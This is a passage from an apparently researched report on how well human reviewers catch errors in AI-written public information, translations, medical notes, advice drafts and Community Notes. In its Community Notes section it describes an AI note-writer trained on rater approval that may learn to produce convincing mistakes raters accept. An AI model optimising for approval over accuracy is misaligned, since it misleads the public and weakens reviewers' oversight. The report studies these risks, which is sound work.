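The best system cost only about 30 cents a paper, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 on each. Another setting of the same model made 704 comments and caught five fewer errors. Some of the comments that didn't catch one of these errors may have pointed to real flaws in the original papers. A person still has to read every comment, and if many are false alarms, the useful ones become rare targets themselves.

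Pooling didn't help with the seven omissions that every system missed. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. A person with a list of what the text must contain might notice such a gap, but adding more checkers of the same kind probably won't catch it.

Nine models that agree can look like nine witnesses, but their votes are worth far less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this by asking nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then:

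Effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models count as nine independent votes if there is no correlation between them, falling to one vote if the correlation is perfect. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

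All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent voting. When all nine models agreed on an answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. In two other sets of questions, the best single model was right more often than the majority vote. Many of these models are now old, so the exact correlation between models' errors may have changed.

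Combining systems helped a lot in Litvak but hardly at all in Kohli, largely because the two studies combined them differently. Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system mentioned it, so adding a system could increase false alarms but never reduce catches. Kohli let the majority decide, so one model that was right could be outvoted by several that shared a mistake. For public information, it therefore makes more sense to let any checker raise a query for a person to settle than to release a draft on majority approval, since models that learned from the same outdated web pages could all approve the £180 limit.

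### A review procedure for one public health notice

Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory finds bacteria in a mountain district's tap water. The health agency's AI drafts a notice: "Residents should boil tap water for one minute before drinking it, even if they use a filter. This advice ends on Thursday." The official guidance requires three minutes above 2,000 metres, where some of the residents live. The AI has also made up the end date, since the advice will stay in force until tests come back clear. The sentence about filters is correct, although a reviewer might think it wrong. The agency could check the draft like this:

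1. Before opening the draft, the reviewer reads the laboratory report and the guidance, and lists the area, the instructions, the end date and any exceptions. The evidence is mixed. Deciding first helped people resist wrong suggestions in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but it did not improve their overall accuracy or the clinicians' scores.
2. The reviewer compares the draft with the list and flags anything missing. None of the experiments above tested this. The reason for including it is that omissions defeated every system in Litvak's test.
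3. The reviewer opens each linked source and reads the whole passage. Nguyen and colleagues found that links save time but make wrong answers more convincing. Reading the whole passage is a sensible precaution without experimental support here.
4. Software highlights doubtful sentences, and the reviewer checks them against the sources. Kamei and colleagues found a clear benefit from highlights. Waiting until the reviewer has read the draft once, and then rereading the unhighlighted sentences, are both untested precautions.
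5. The reviewer flags each problem without having to write the correction, and a colleague rewrites the sentence. *Bias in the Loop* supports the first part, since having to type a correction made people report fewer errors. Splitting the work is the researchers' own untested suggestion.
6. The colleague cites the passage in the guidance that justifies each change. This step has no experimental support. It is there to prevent false corrections.
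7. A named official approves the final text, and any later AI edit sends it back to step 2. The experiments offer no evidence that this catches more errors. It provides accountability and keeps the published text the same as the checked one.

The first two steps give the reviewer the best chance of finding the missing three-minute rule, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. A highlighting tool that compares the draft with the laboratory report should mark the invented end date. If the reviewer flags the sentence about filters, the colleague will look for a passage that justifies deleting it, find none and leave it in.

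All this could take half an hour while people are drinking the water. The agency could therefore immediately send a short warning, in wording that staff approved before the emergency, with only the place name to fill in and check. The warning would need to give the longer boiling time to be safe at any altitude.

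## Translations and transcripts with and without a professional's check

If the water agency also has to issue its notice in Spanish and Somali, it can measure the quality of those translations more exactly than that of most AI-written advice. The English notice already contains what each translation should say, so nobody has to write a model answer first. A bilingual expert can compare an AI translation and a professional one with the same English sentence, without knowing which is which. This grades only the translation, so if the English notice gives the wrong boiling time, a perfect Somali version will give it too.

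### AI and professionals in four languages

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared AI and professional translations of the written instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital gives families when a child goes home. They took 34 sets of instructions issued in 2023 and 2024 and obtained two translations of each into four languages, one from professional translators and one from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred this tool, which is built specifically for translation, to a general language model because they were worried about fabrications. Nobody corrected the AI's versions, so the study does not test AI with human review.

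Other professional translators then graded 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, with the same person grading both versions of each section. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair a child's care, or harm the child. In one example, "feeding tube" became "test tube" in an instruction for parents to check that the tube was in the right place before each feed. In another, the changes in sensation to expect after surgery became changes "in poetry".

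| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: AI | Professional | Whole instructions with at least one: AI | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Somali, only 12 of the AI's 148 sections were free of such errors. In Spanish, the AI and the professionals each had ten flawed sections, though the AI's text was less fluent. A reviewer could still have caught some of the AI's ten. The gap in flawed sets of Spanish instructions (eight against four) could be due to chance, but 34 sets are too few to rule out a real difference.

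The graders may sometimes have recognised the AI output by its awkward phrasing. The results also apply to only one tool, and newer ones may do better.

AI translation looks safer when errors are counted by sentence instead of by section. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation of patient-specific discharge instructions* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90% of sentences right in both Spanish and Chinese. But if one sentence in ten is wrong and a section has four sentences, about 34% of sections contain a mistake (1 − 0.9⁴). *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in the same study was lower for Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. Russian has many speakers, so the number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a system will translate into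 a language.

Results can differ even within one language. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested the September 2024 versions of three public tools on four short texts. A professional translator found nothing potentially harmful in the Vietnamese translations, whereas 41% of the Seattle sections had failed in Vietnamese. Four short texts are a small sample, but the difference is a good reason for an agency to test its own tool on its own documents. Good translation into Spanish also doesn't guarantee good answers in Spanish, since chatbots did worse on voting questions in Spanish than in English.

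### Correcting a draft or translating from scratch

There is little evidence on how much a professional's check improves AI translations of health or government texts. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics*, published in August 2026, still leaves a comparison of manual translation with AI translation plus expert editing to future studies.

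The closest test so far is by Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*. They translated 20 discharge texts from a children's hospital into six languages in three ways, using ChatGPT-4o alone, a professional alone, and a professional correcting ChatGPT-4o's draft, which translators call post-editing. A group of 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

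In Armenian, overall quality averaged 2.4 for the AI alone, 3.6 for professionals and 3.9 for post-editing. Post-edited texts also scored higher than professional translations in Bengali and Spanish, where the AI alone did about as well as the professionals. In Arabic, Chinese and Somali, post-edited texts and professional translations scored about the same. Post-editing took 7.1 minutes per text on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch.

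ChatGPT-4o's Somali drafts were among the worst, yet post-editing them took only 3.9 minutes per text, compared with 21 minutes for a fresh translation. The edited texts scored lower than the professional translations for completeness and fluency. The Armenian drafts were also poor, but post-editing them took 11.2 minutes and the result was better than the professional version. The Somali editing may have been too light, but Brewster and colleagues report average ratings and don't count the errors that editors caught or missed, so a text with an average of 4 out of 5 could still contain a wrong dose.

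#### What the error counts show

Most error counts come from text other than public information. For *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues at Google (2024) had experts mark every error in translations of general test material, then converted the errors into penalty points according to severity. The table gives the average points per passage before and after a professional edited the translation. Lower scores are better.

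| Starting text | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Strong machine draft | 3.30 → 2.98 | 2.22 → 1.87 |
| Average machine draft | 6.45 → 3.83 | 3.98 → 2.23 |
| New professional translation | 3.79 → 3.53 | 2.05 → 1.91 |

Editing removed more than 40% of the points from the average drafts but only 10% to 16% from the strong ones. In the strong German draft, editors mainly fixed small flaws. The share of error-free passages rose from about 34% to 46%, but the number of major errors fell by only about 4%. Editing also made some passages worse.

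The editors changed 68% of the passages in the strong German machine draft but only 35% of those in the professional translation, even though the professional translation had more penalty points. Liu, Riley and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar machine wording makes errors easier to notice, an advantage that would shrink as machine text becomes more natural. When an AI system edited the professional German translation, the score improved from 3.79 to 2.76, much more than when a second professional edited it.

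The paper assumes that post-editing costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch. *Direction matters* cites an analysis of 90 million words in 11 language pairs that fits this assumption. Post-editing was 66% faster on average, so it took about 60% of the time, but results ranged from 130% faster to 7% slower depending on the language pair.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how many serious errors professionals miss by planting 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Twenty-four professional translators edited the texts in Italian or Dutch with the English alongside. Six worked without doubtful words highlighted, and they caught 44% of the planted errors. Three of these six missed an error that turned "no significant differences" into "significant differences", and only one noticed two swapped numbers. Translators who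 saw doubtful words highlighted caught 60% to 63%, although most of them said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors.

Sarti and colleagues also had other translators mark the errors in a sample of the texts. Editors working without highlights reduced major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian (65%) but only from 39 to 24 in Dutch (38%). With three editors per language, the difference may be due more to the individual editors than to the languages.

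Quality can also depend on how thorough the editor is asked to be. *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* compared human translation of survey questions with full post-editing, which aims at the standard of human work, and light post-editing, which fixes only what is necessary. In German, full post-editing left about as many errors as human translation, while light post-editing left more. In Russian, neither differed reliably from human translation.

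#### How good an editor each language needs

To match the professionals' error rate in the Seattle results, an editor of the AI's text would have to repair 86% of the flawed Somali sections, 67% of the Vietnamese and 62% of the Chinese, without introducing new mistakes. An editor who repaired only 44%, the share of planted errors that professionals caught without highlights, would leave clinically impactful errors in about 51% of all Somali sections, four times the professionals' rate. The same editor would reduce the Spanish rate from 7% to about 4%, below the professionals' rate.

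The calculation is rough because it applies a catch rate from Italian and Dutch to other languages and different errors. Still, it suggests that a translator given Somali drafts as bad as Seattle's should start again from the English. The Somali ratings for overall quality in the study by Brewster and colleagues indicate that post-editing may be enough when the drafts are better.

### Dictated notes before language models

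Human checking had a much more impressive result with dictated medical notes. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, and are the share of 217 notes that contained at least one clinically significant error, rather than a count of errors.

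Doctors at two US health care organisations dictated the notes in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

| Version | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
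| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. The later counts include any mistakes the reviewers introduced, so these are net reductions. Medical notes are written mainly for staff, so they are indirect evidence about information given to the public, though the closest available.

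The transcriptionists had several advantages over someone who checks an AI-written letter. They could compare the text with a recording of exactly what it should contain. The software made more than seven errors per 100 words, so they had good reason to expect mistakes. Many of the errors were obvious, as when "follow up in 3 to 5 days" became "neck veins are evaluated".

The doctors knew what they had meant to say, but they were checking text that already looked finished. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that some doctors don't review their notes thoroughly, if at all.

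Newer AI tools listen to a consultation and write a summary, so doctors have to look for different errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which about 1.5% of the sentences in these summaries contained invented material, and the summaries left out clinically relevant content from about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts. The 91% figure from 2018 is a poor guide to what reviewers will catch now, because a fluent summary with something missing is much closer to an AI-written benefits letter than an error like "neck veins are evaluated" is.

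### Eight reviewers, one translation

Most of these studies provide little evidence of how much the result depends on who does the checking. In January 2026, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026, *Fluent but not fail-safe*) translated 310 German radiology reports into English with DeepL, a widely used translation service. Eight radiologists in Heidelberg compared the translations with the originals, scored them and corrected whatever they thought was wrong. All eight checked the same 30 reports, and each of the other 280 was checked by a single radiologist. The reports were meant for doctors, so this too is only the closest available evidence.

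The radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. Some errors were serious. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung" (increased hardening of tissue) as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. Elsewhere it named the wrong joint.

The eight radiologists barely agreed about the quality of the translations of the 30 shared reports. Their agreement was 0.078 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At least one radiologist rated the translation poor or unusable for 18 of the reports, but two or more did so for only eight. For each of the other ten, a hospital that assigned one of these radiologists at random would have had a one in eight chance of picking the one who objected. There was no agreed correct version, so that radiologist may have seen an error the other seven missed or may just have been a stricter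 rater.

Seibold and colleagues report much better agreement on the corrections themselves. The corrected versions scored an average of 83 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. But all eight readers had edited the same draft, so most of the wording would have matched whatever they changed, and if they had changed nothing, the score would have been 100. The more useful finding is that several readers often corrected the same phrase, even if they chose different words. A hospital could therefore learn more by comparing reviewers' corrections than by asking them for a score.

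Automated methods didn't reliably identify the translated reports that needed human review. None clearly beat chance at identifying the 18 reports to which at least one radiologist objected. Two language models did moderately well at identifying the eight to which at least two objected, but a service that used them to choose which translations to send for review would still release some bad ones unchecked.

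The eight radiologists knew the subject but were not translators, and six of them were still in training. The US health rule requires a qualified translator, who would have the language skills but might not know which joint the report referred to. For technical texts, a hospital may need both language skills and subject knowledge, from one person or two.

### The professional standard is uneven too

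In Seattle, professional translators left at least one clinically impactful error in 59% of the Chinese instructions. An earlier study of Haitian Creole, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), found potentially significant errors in 8.3% of professional translations, compared with 23.3% of Google Translate's and 33.3% of ChatGPT's. Liu, Riley and colleagues found that an existing professional translation from Chinese into English scored 5.63 penalty points per passage, the worst of all the versions tested and much worse than the average machine draft, while the new professional translation scored 2.05. An agency that pays for a professional check therefore still has to test the quality of that work.

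A comparison of checked and unchecked translations also has to consider what people receive while they wait. Martos and colleagues write that hospitals commonly need several days to get a translation, and by then the family has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. For many of the others, the alternative to an unchecked translation was probably instructions in English.

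Kokorelias and colleagues propose stricter checks for riskier communication. Staff could use AI translation for appointment notices after basic verification, and for routine discharge instructions if a clinician or other staff member verifies them. Consent discussions and complex diagnoses would need a professional interpreter. They also want hospitals to test accuracy locally first. This is essential because an AI translation of the same discharge instruction may be fairly safe in Spanish but dangerous in Somali.

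For discharge instructions, their framework asks for bilingual verification only "if feasible". A nurse who doesn't read Somali can't review a Somali translation, however well the nurse knows the treatment. Translating it back into English is a weak substitute. Kokorelias and colleagues cite tests in which AI translations into some non-European languages kept only 36% to 76% of their meaning when translated back, and a nurse can't tell from a garbled result which of the two translations went wrong.

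## Public services where people check each answer first

At Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales, supervisors check answers drafted by an AI tool called Caddy before advisers pass them on to clients. When a client phones about benefits, debt or housing, the adviser types a question into Caddy, which searches the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A more experienced supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Once the supervisor approves the answer, the adviser explains it to the client. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes these steps, based on a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of the Greater Manchester branch, which built the first version of Caddy.

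Two people therefore handle every answer, and they know different things. The supervisor knows the rules, but only the adviser, who may be a trainee, has heard the client. Suppose the woman who cares for her father phones, and the adviser forgets to tell Caddy that she is self-employed. The supervisor may approve an answer that would be right for an employee, but the adviser can still notice the mismatch when explaining the answer to her. Two reviewers who check the same draft against the same page don't have this advantage.

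Before Caddy, trainees sent their hard questions to a supervisor by chat, and the supervisor worked out the answer. With Caddy, the tool wrote the answer and the supervisor checked it.

### What the Caddy trial measured

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit, helped develop Caddy and tested it in a randomised trial. According to *Caddy*, the government's summary, 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and a validated answer took about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool. Those advisers were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

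Accounts of the time saved differ slightly. i.AI reports that Caddy halved the time taken to respond to questions, while Stanford Law School reports a 60% fall, from ten minutes to four. Sky News' *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. Sky News may have confused the length of a call with the wait for an answer, because a four-minute wait would take up the whole of a four-minute call. Either way, the saving seems substantial even with the supervisor's check included, so review before release can evidently be quick enough for a live phone call.

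The trial provides much less evidence about accuracy. The 80% approval rate doesn't measure it, because a supervisor can approve a wrong draft, and can change a correct one to add context or make it clearer. Stanford Law School nevertheless concludes from that rate that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten. The published results don't include an independent grading of the approved answers. The advisers' confidence doesn't establish accuracy either, since the freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues also became more confident in wrong answers.

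The trial also compared advisers who had Caddy and a supervisor with advisers who didn't have Caddy. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to buy the tool, but it can't isolate the effect of the supervisor's check, because no group received Caddy's drafts unchecked. Supervisors revised or held back about one draft in five, so they stopped errors in at most that share. The true figure is probably lower, because some drafts fell short when the adviser's question was vague or the two sources didn't cover a specialised problem, and a supervisor might improve such a draft even if everything in it was true.

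Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* reports fabrications and fictional legal cases in financial advice from chatbots. Caddy answers from approved sources, so those chatbots' errors are weak evidence of how it would perform without supervisors.

i.AI doesn't seem to have published a full report of the trial. Its publications page, *Insights*, lists evaluation reports for two other tools, Consult and Extract, but only a blog post for Caddy. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the unit itself refers readers to "some details" of Caddy's evaluation. The Extract report shows what a fuller evaluation can establish. i.AI analysed more than 400 digital planning records and concluded that the tool often produced a good draft but that users had to review and correct it. For Caddy, i.AI explains the supervisor's check as a way to reduce the risk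 of fabrication, and hasn't published figures on how well it does so.

Citizens Advice has another reason to keep the supervisor, which would hold even if Caddy's drafts were nearly always right. Organisations that give immigration advice in Britain need accreditation. In SCVO's *Building Caddy*, Pearson explains that Caddy fits these rules because it doesn't advise anyone directly and a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates every response.

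### Letters that confirm debt advice

The Money Advice Trust, a British charity, runs National Debtline, a phone service. After a call, clients receive a letter that records the advice and lists their next steps. In 2026 the charity tested an AI tool that drafts these letters from the call transcript and the client's record. Joseph (2026) reports in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that two pilots produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and a further 47% needed only edits that took less than two or three minutes. The remaining letters, fewer than 8%, needed more work.

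Joseph, the charity's director of strategy, also writes that staff must always review the letters to avoid "inaccuracies or assumptions". The pilot results support that advice less directly than they seem to, because they group edits by how long they took. Changing "£500 a month" to "£50 a month" takes a few seconds but could prevent a missed rent payment, while rewriting a stiff opening paragraph takes longer and prevents no such harm. Counting the edits that corrected a fact would be a much better measure of the danger of sending the letters unread.

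An adviser who reviews a letter about their own call knows what they said, which is an advantage over a Caddy supervisor. Doctors who signed their own dictated notes had the same advantage and removed about half of the serious errors that reached them. Clients would probably find it hard to spot errors the adviser missed in a debt letter, since people often rely on the letter because they can't remember the call. The charity plans to test how the letters affect what clients do next, which would be better evidence than the approval rate or the editing time.

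### Drafts that doctors and nurses mostly don't use

Health systems have the longest history of recording how people check AI-written answers, because patient-record software can also log what staff do with each draft. For other services, these logs are only the closest available evidence.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used the AI's drafts 19.4% of the time, well below the 80% at Citizens Advice. Changes to the AI's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Replies went out 6.76% sooner, although staff needed slightly more steps to send them. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff saw many drafts they didn't need.

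An earlier study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, covered 122 doctors in San Diego. With drafts available, they spent longer reading messages and just as long replying, and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts and nearly all drafts needed edits. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

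Some of the four fifths of New York drafts that went unused may have been correct but rejected for their style, since doctors preferred short drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones. Discarding drafts keeps some errors from patients, unless a discarded draft has already influenced the clinician's thinking.

In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth presented an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They compared AI-written replies with clinicians' replies and found that the AI's were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly sick. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her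 diet. A doctor replaced this by asking whether she could be pregnant.

Comparing the draft with a reference on reflux drugs would not have revealed that omission. The doctor had to think about the patient before the text. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) similarly says that busy clinicians must go beyond the patient's message and apply other checklists to catch omissions.

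The Dartmouth team warns that doctors may spend more time correcting drafts than they would writing replies themselves. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that doctors will benefit substantially only when they change less than 30% of a draft. Colleagues tell Burdick that drafts of short messages already save them about a quarter of their time. The team estimated the amount of editing from differences between texts and has not yet measured how long doctors spend on it. Training the AI on the clinicians' own way of writing reduced the estimated editing by 26%.

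### How to read a high approval rate

A service that approves 80% of drafts unchanged may have good drafts or inattentive reviewers. The three hypothetical services below each handle 1,000 drafts and approve 800 of them unchanged.

| Service | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts put right | Correct drafts reworded | Wrong drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling drafts, reviewers who catch every error | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
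| Good drafts, reviewers who mostly fix the style | 50 | 15 | 185 | 35 |
| Poor drafts, reviewers who miss two thirds of the errors | 300 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell these services apart, even though one sends out no wrong answers and another sends out 200. A rise in the rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the supervisors have stopped reading closely. In the planted-error experiment with doctors, an approval log would have counted every wrong draft sent unchanged as a success.

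Drafts can also need less editing for reasons that have little to do with facts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (2026) compared draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients, written by a commercial records system and by a hospital's own AI tools. Clinicians thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing. The largest improvements were in completeness and empathy, and the differences in correctness were smaller.

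The time reviewers spend on each approval is a hint of how carefully they check. i.AI's Consult sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. It doesn't produce public information, but one evaluation of it illustrates the problem. The 125 reviewers kept Consult's suggested themes for 73% of responses and took 19 seconds over each. i.AI presents this as evidence that the tool speeds up the work. Nineteen seconds may be plenty for a one-line response, but it would suggest too little checking if the response were a page of argument.

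A service has to measure the catch rate directly to tell good drafts from inattentive reviewers. Experts would grade a random sample of the AI's original drafts against complete answers prepared in advance, without knowing what the supervisor decided. Grading the final versions in the same way would then give the catch rate and the false correction rate. If 40 of 400 sampled drafts were wrong and supervisors had corrected 28 of them, the catch rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%. That range is wide, but it would rule out reviewers who miss two thirds of the errors. At 15 minutes a draft, grading the sample once would take 100 hours, a modest amount of time for a tool that dozens of offices use.

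i.AI has done something close to this for Consult. In an evaluation with the Scottish Government, expert reviewers also went through each of more than 2,000 responses by hand to provide a benchmark. For GOV.UK Chat, the government's public chatbot, the team measured accuracy in its pilots, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Caddy's published results have no equivalent. One method that i.AI suggests for judging a tool's performance is to have a supervisor check what a user produces with it. This works only if the supervisor is reliable, which is the very thing a service that depends on review needs to find out.

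*Building better frontline services*, i.AI's more recent account, gives Caddy "a 90% approval rating from advisers". This appears to measure how satisfied advisers are with the tool, so it doesn't show that the share of drafts supervisors approve has risen from 80%.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

The social media platform X relies on volunteers to check AI-written notes before it displays them. Under its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. An algorithm uses past ratings to identify raters who tend to disagree, and X displays a note only if raters from both sides find it helpful. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to qualify. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have run AI systems that propose notes. These notes face the same test,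 and X labels them as AI-written for raters.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that passed review and were displayed. The researchers work for X, which runs the programme, but the company publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check such figures.

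Two independent analyses of earlier data seem to contradict each other. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) examined all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of their AI writer's notes and 18% of the human notes.

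Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of posts. At the time, AI writers could work only on posts that enough users had already flagged, while people could write notes on any post, including posts that hardly anyone sees. On the same posts, AI notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. Individual raters liked the AI notes better, by the equivalent of about ten percentage points among politically central raters.

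Li and Bakker also looked at the reasons raters gave, which are more informative about accuracy. When raters had reservations about a note, they marked it "incorrect" about as often when AI wrote it (24.0%) as when a person did (22.6%), and the difference could be due to chance. They complained less about bias and poor sources in the AI's notes but more often said the notes weren't needed, in many cases because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. So raters preferred the AI's notes because of their neutral wording and better sources, not because they found fewer mistakes in them.

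Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. The result is encouraging for this kind of check, but the study predates the AI writers.

X also trains its AI writer on what raters have found helpful. A second model discards drafts that raters would probably reject, and a third deletes proposed notes after as few as three ratings if they seem likely to fail. This saves the volunteers a lot of work, since X's writer accounts for 52% of displayed notes but only 22% of ratings. But it also makes approval weaker evidence that a note is true, because the system learns to produce whatever raters approve, which may include convincing mistakes. Training Caddy on its supervisors' thumbs-ups would carry the same risk. Requiring agreement between opposing groups should stop many one-sided claims, but it won't stop errors that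 both groups believe.

One strength of Community Notes is that an unrated note stays hidden, so mistakes aren't published just because nobody checked them. Caddy has the same safeguard in principle, but its supervisors, unlike volunteer raters, are under pressure to click thumbs up because they know a client is waiting on the phone.

This review process keeps many good corrections from appearing. Most notes, whether written by AI or people, never get enough ratings for a verdict. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one displayed, and findings that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. A late correction on X still reaches some readers, but a health agency issuing a boil-water notice could not wait for ten volunteers to agree.

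### What reviewers say about the work

The clearest complaints about reviewing come from offices in general, not from public information services. Tate and Yang's 2026 article, *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry and conversations with other organisations. They write that the person drafting a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer the rest, but with AI the drafter does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. Someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour or less, even in a field they know little about, and an expert then spends hours correcting it.

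Tate and Yang report that some reviewers "let it go" when they can't keep up. They describe burnout and high turnover among experts, whose junior replacements are more willing to trust the AI and approve its work quickly. These percentages describe a trend rather than measure it, and a panel may attract people with complaints. But the account fits the earlier staffing calculation for a national service. It also suggests that the approval rate could rise as review quality falls, because the people most likely to object are the ones who leave.

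Caddy's supervisors may be better off than Tate and Yang's experts. The questions are short, and checking a draft with links should take less effort than finding the answer from scratch. The supervisors were also getting too many questions before the tool was introduced. But some advisers in the pilot complained about waiting for a supervisor, and asked to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases. Citizens Advice was exploring this for experienced advisers in 2025. An experienced adviser may well know the rules as well as a supervisor does, but the client would no longer benefit from two people's different knowledge.

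The charity also wants to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that supervisors don't need to check, and might eventually use it in a chatbot for the public. Pearson said the aim was to automate responses that are consistently correct. More than 40 local offices now use Caddy, and over 70 more are waiting. i.AI said in its early descriptions that people checked every response, but it recently said that Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed", without specifying when that is.

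A bank of approved answers could free supervisors for harder questions and let experts spend an hour on each entry instead of a minute. But if the charity adds answers because supervisors have often approved them, a mistake that supervisors regularly miss, such as last year's £180 earnings limit, would get in as easily as a correct answer. Every later client would receive it without a check. Experts would need to check each entry against the current rules before adding it, and again whenever those rules change.

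## Chatbots that answer before anyone can check

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer a question about tax, benefits or visas. A person needs much longer to read the question, the answer and the official page it is based on. Even with Caddy, where a supervisor is standing by, a checked answer takes about four minutes.

Checking a chatbot's answers before they are sent can be impractical even with enough staff. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions between its quiet release on 26 March 2026 and its official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May, or about 300 a day. At two minutes per check, a day's answers would take ten hours to review, which two people could do in a normal shift. But people who asked at night would have to wait until morning, and the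 service's main promise is an answer in seconds at any hour.

Staffing becomes the obstacle to checking answers if the chatbot takes over much of the work of the government's helplines. The helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an independent test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes. By the earlier calculation, checking 100,000 answers would take about 476 people on duty every day.

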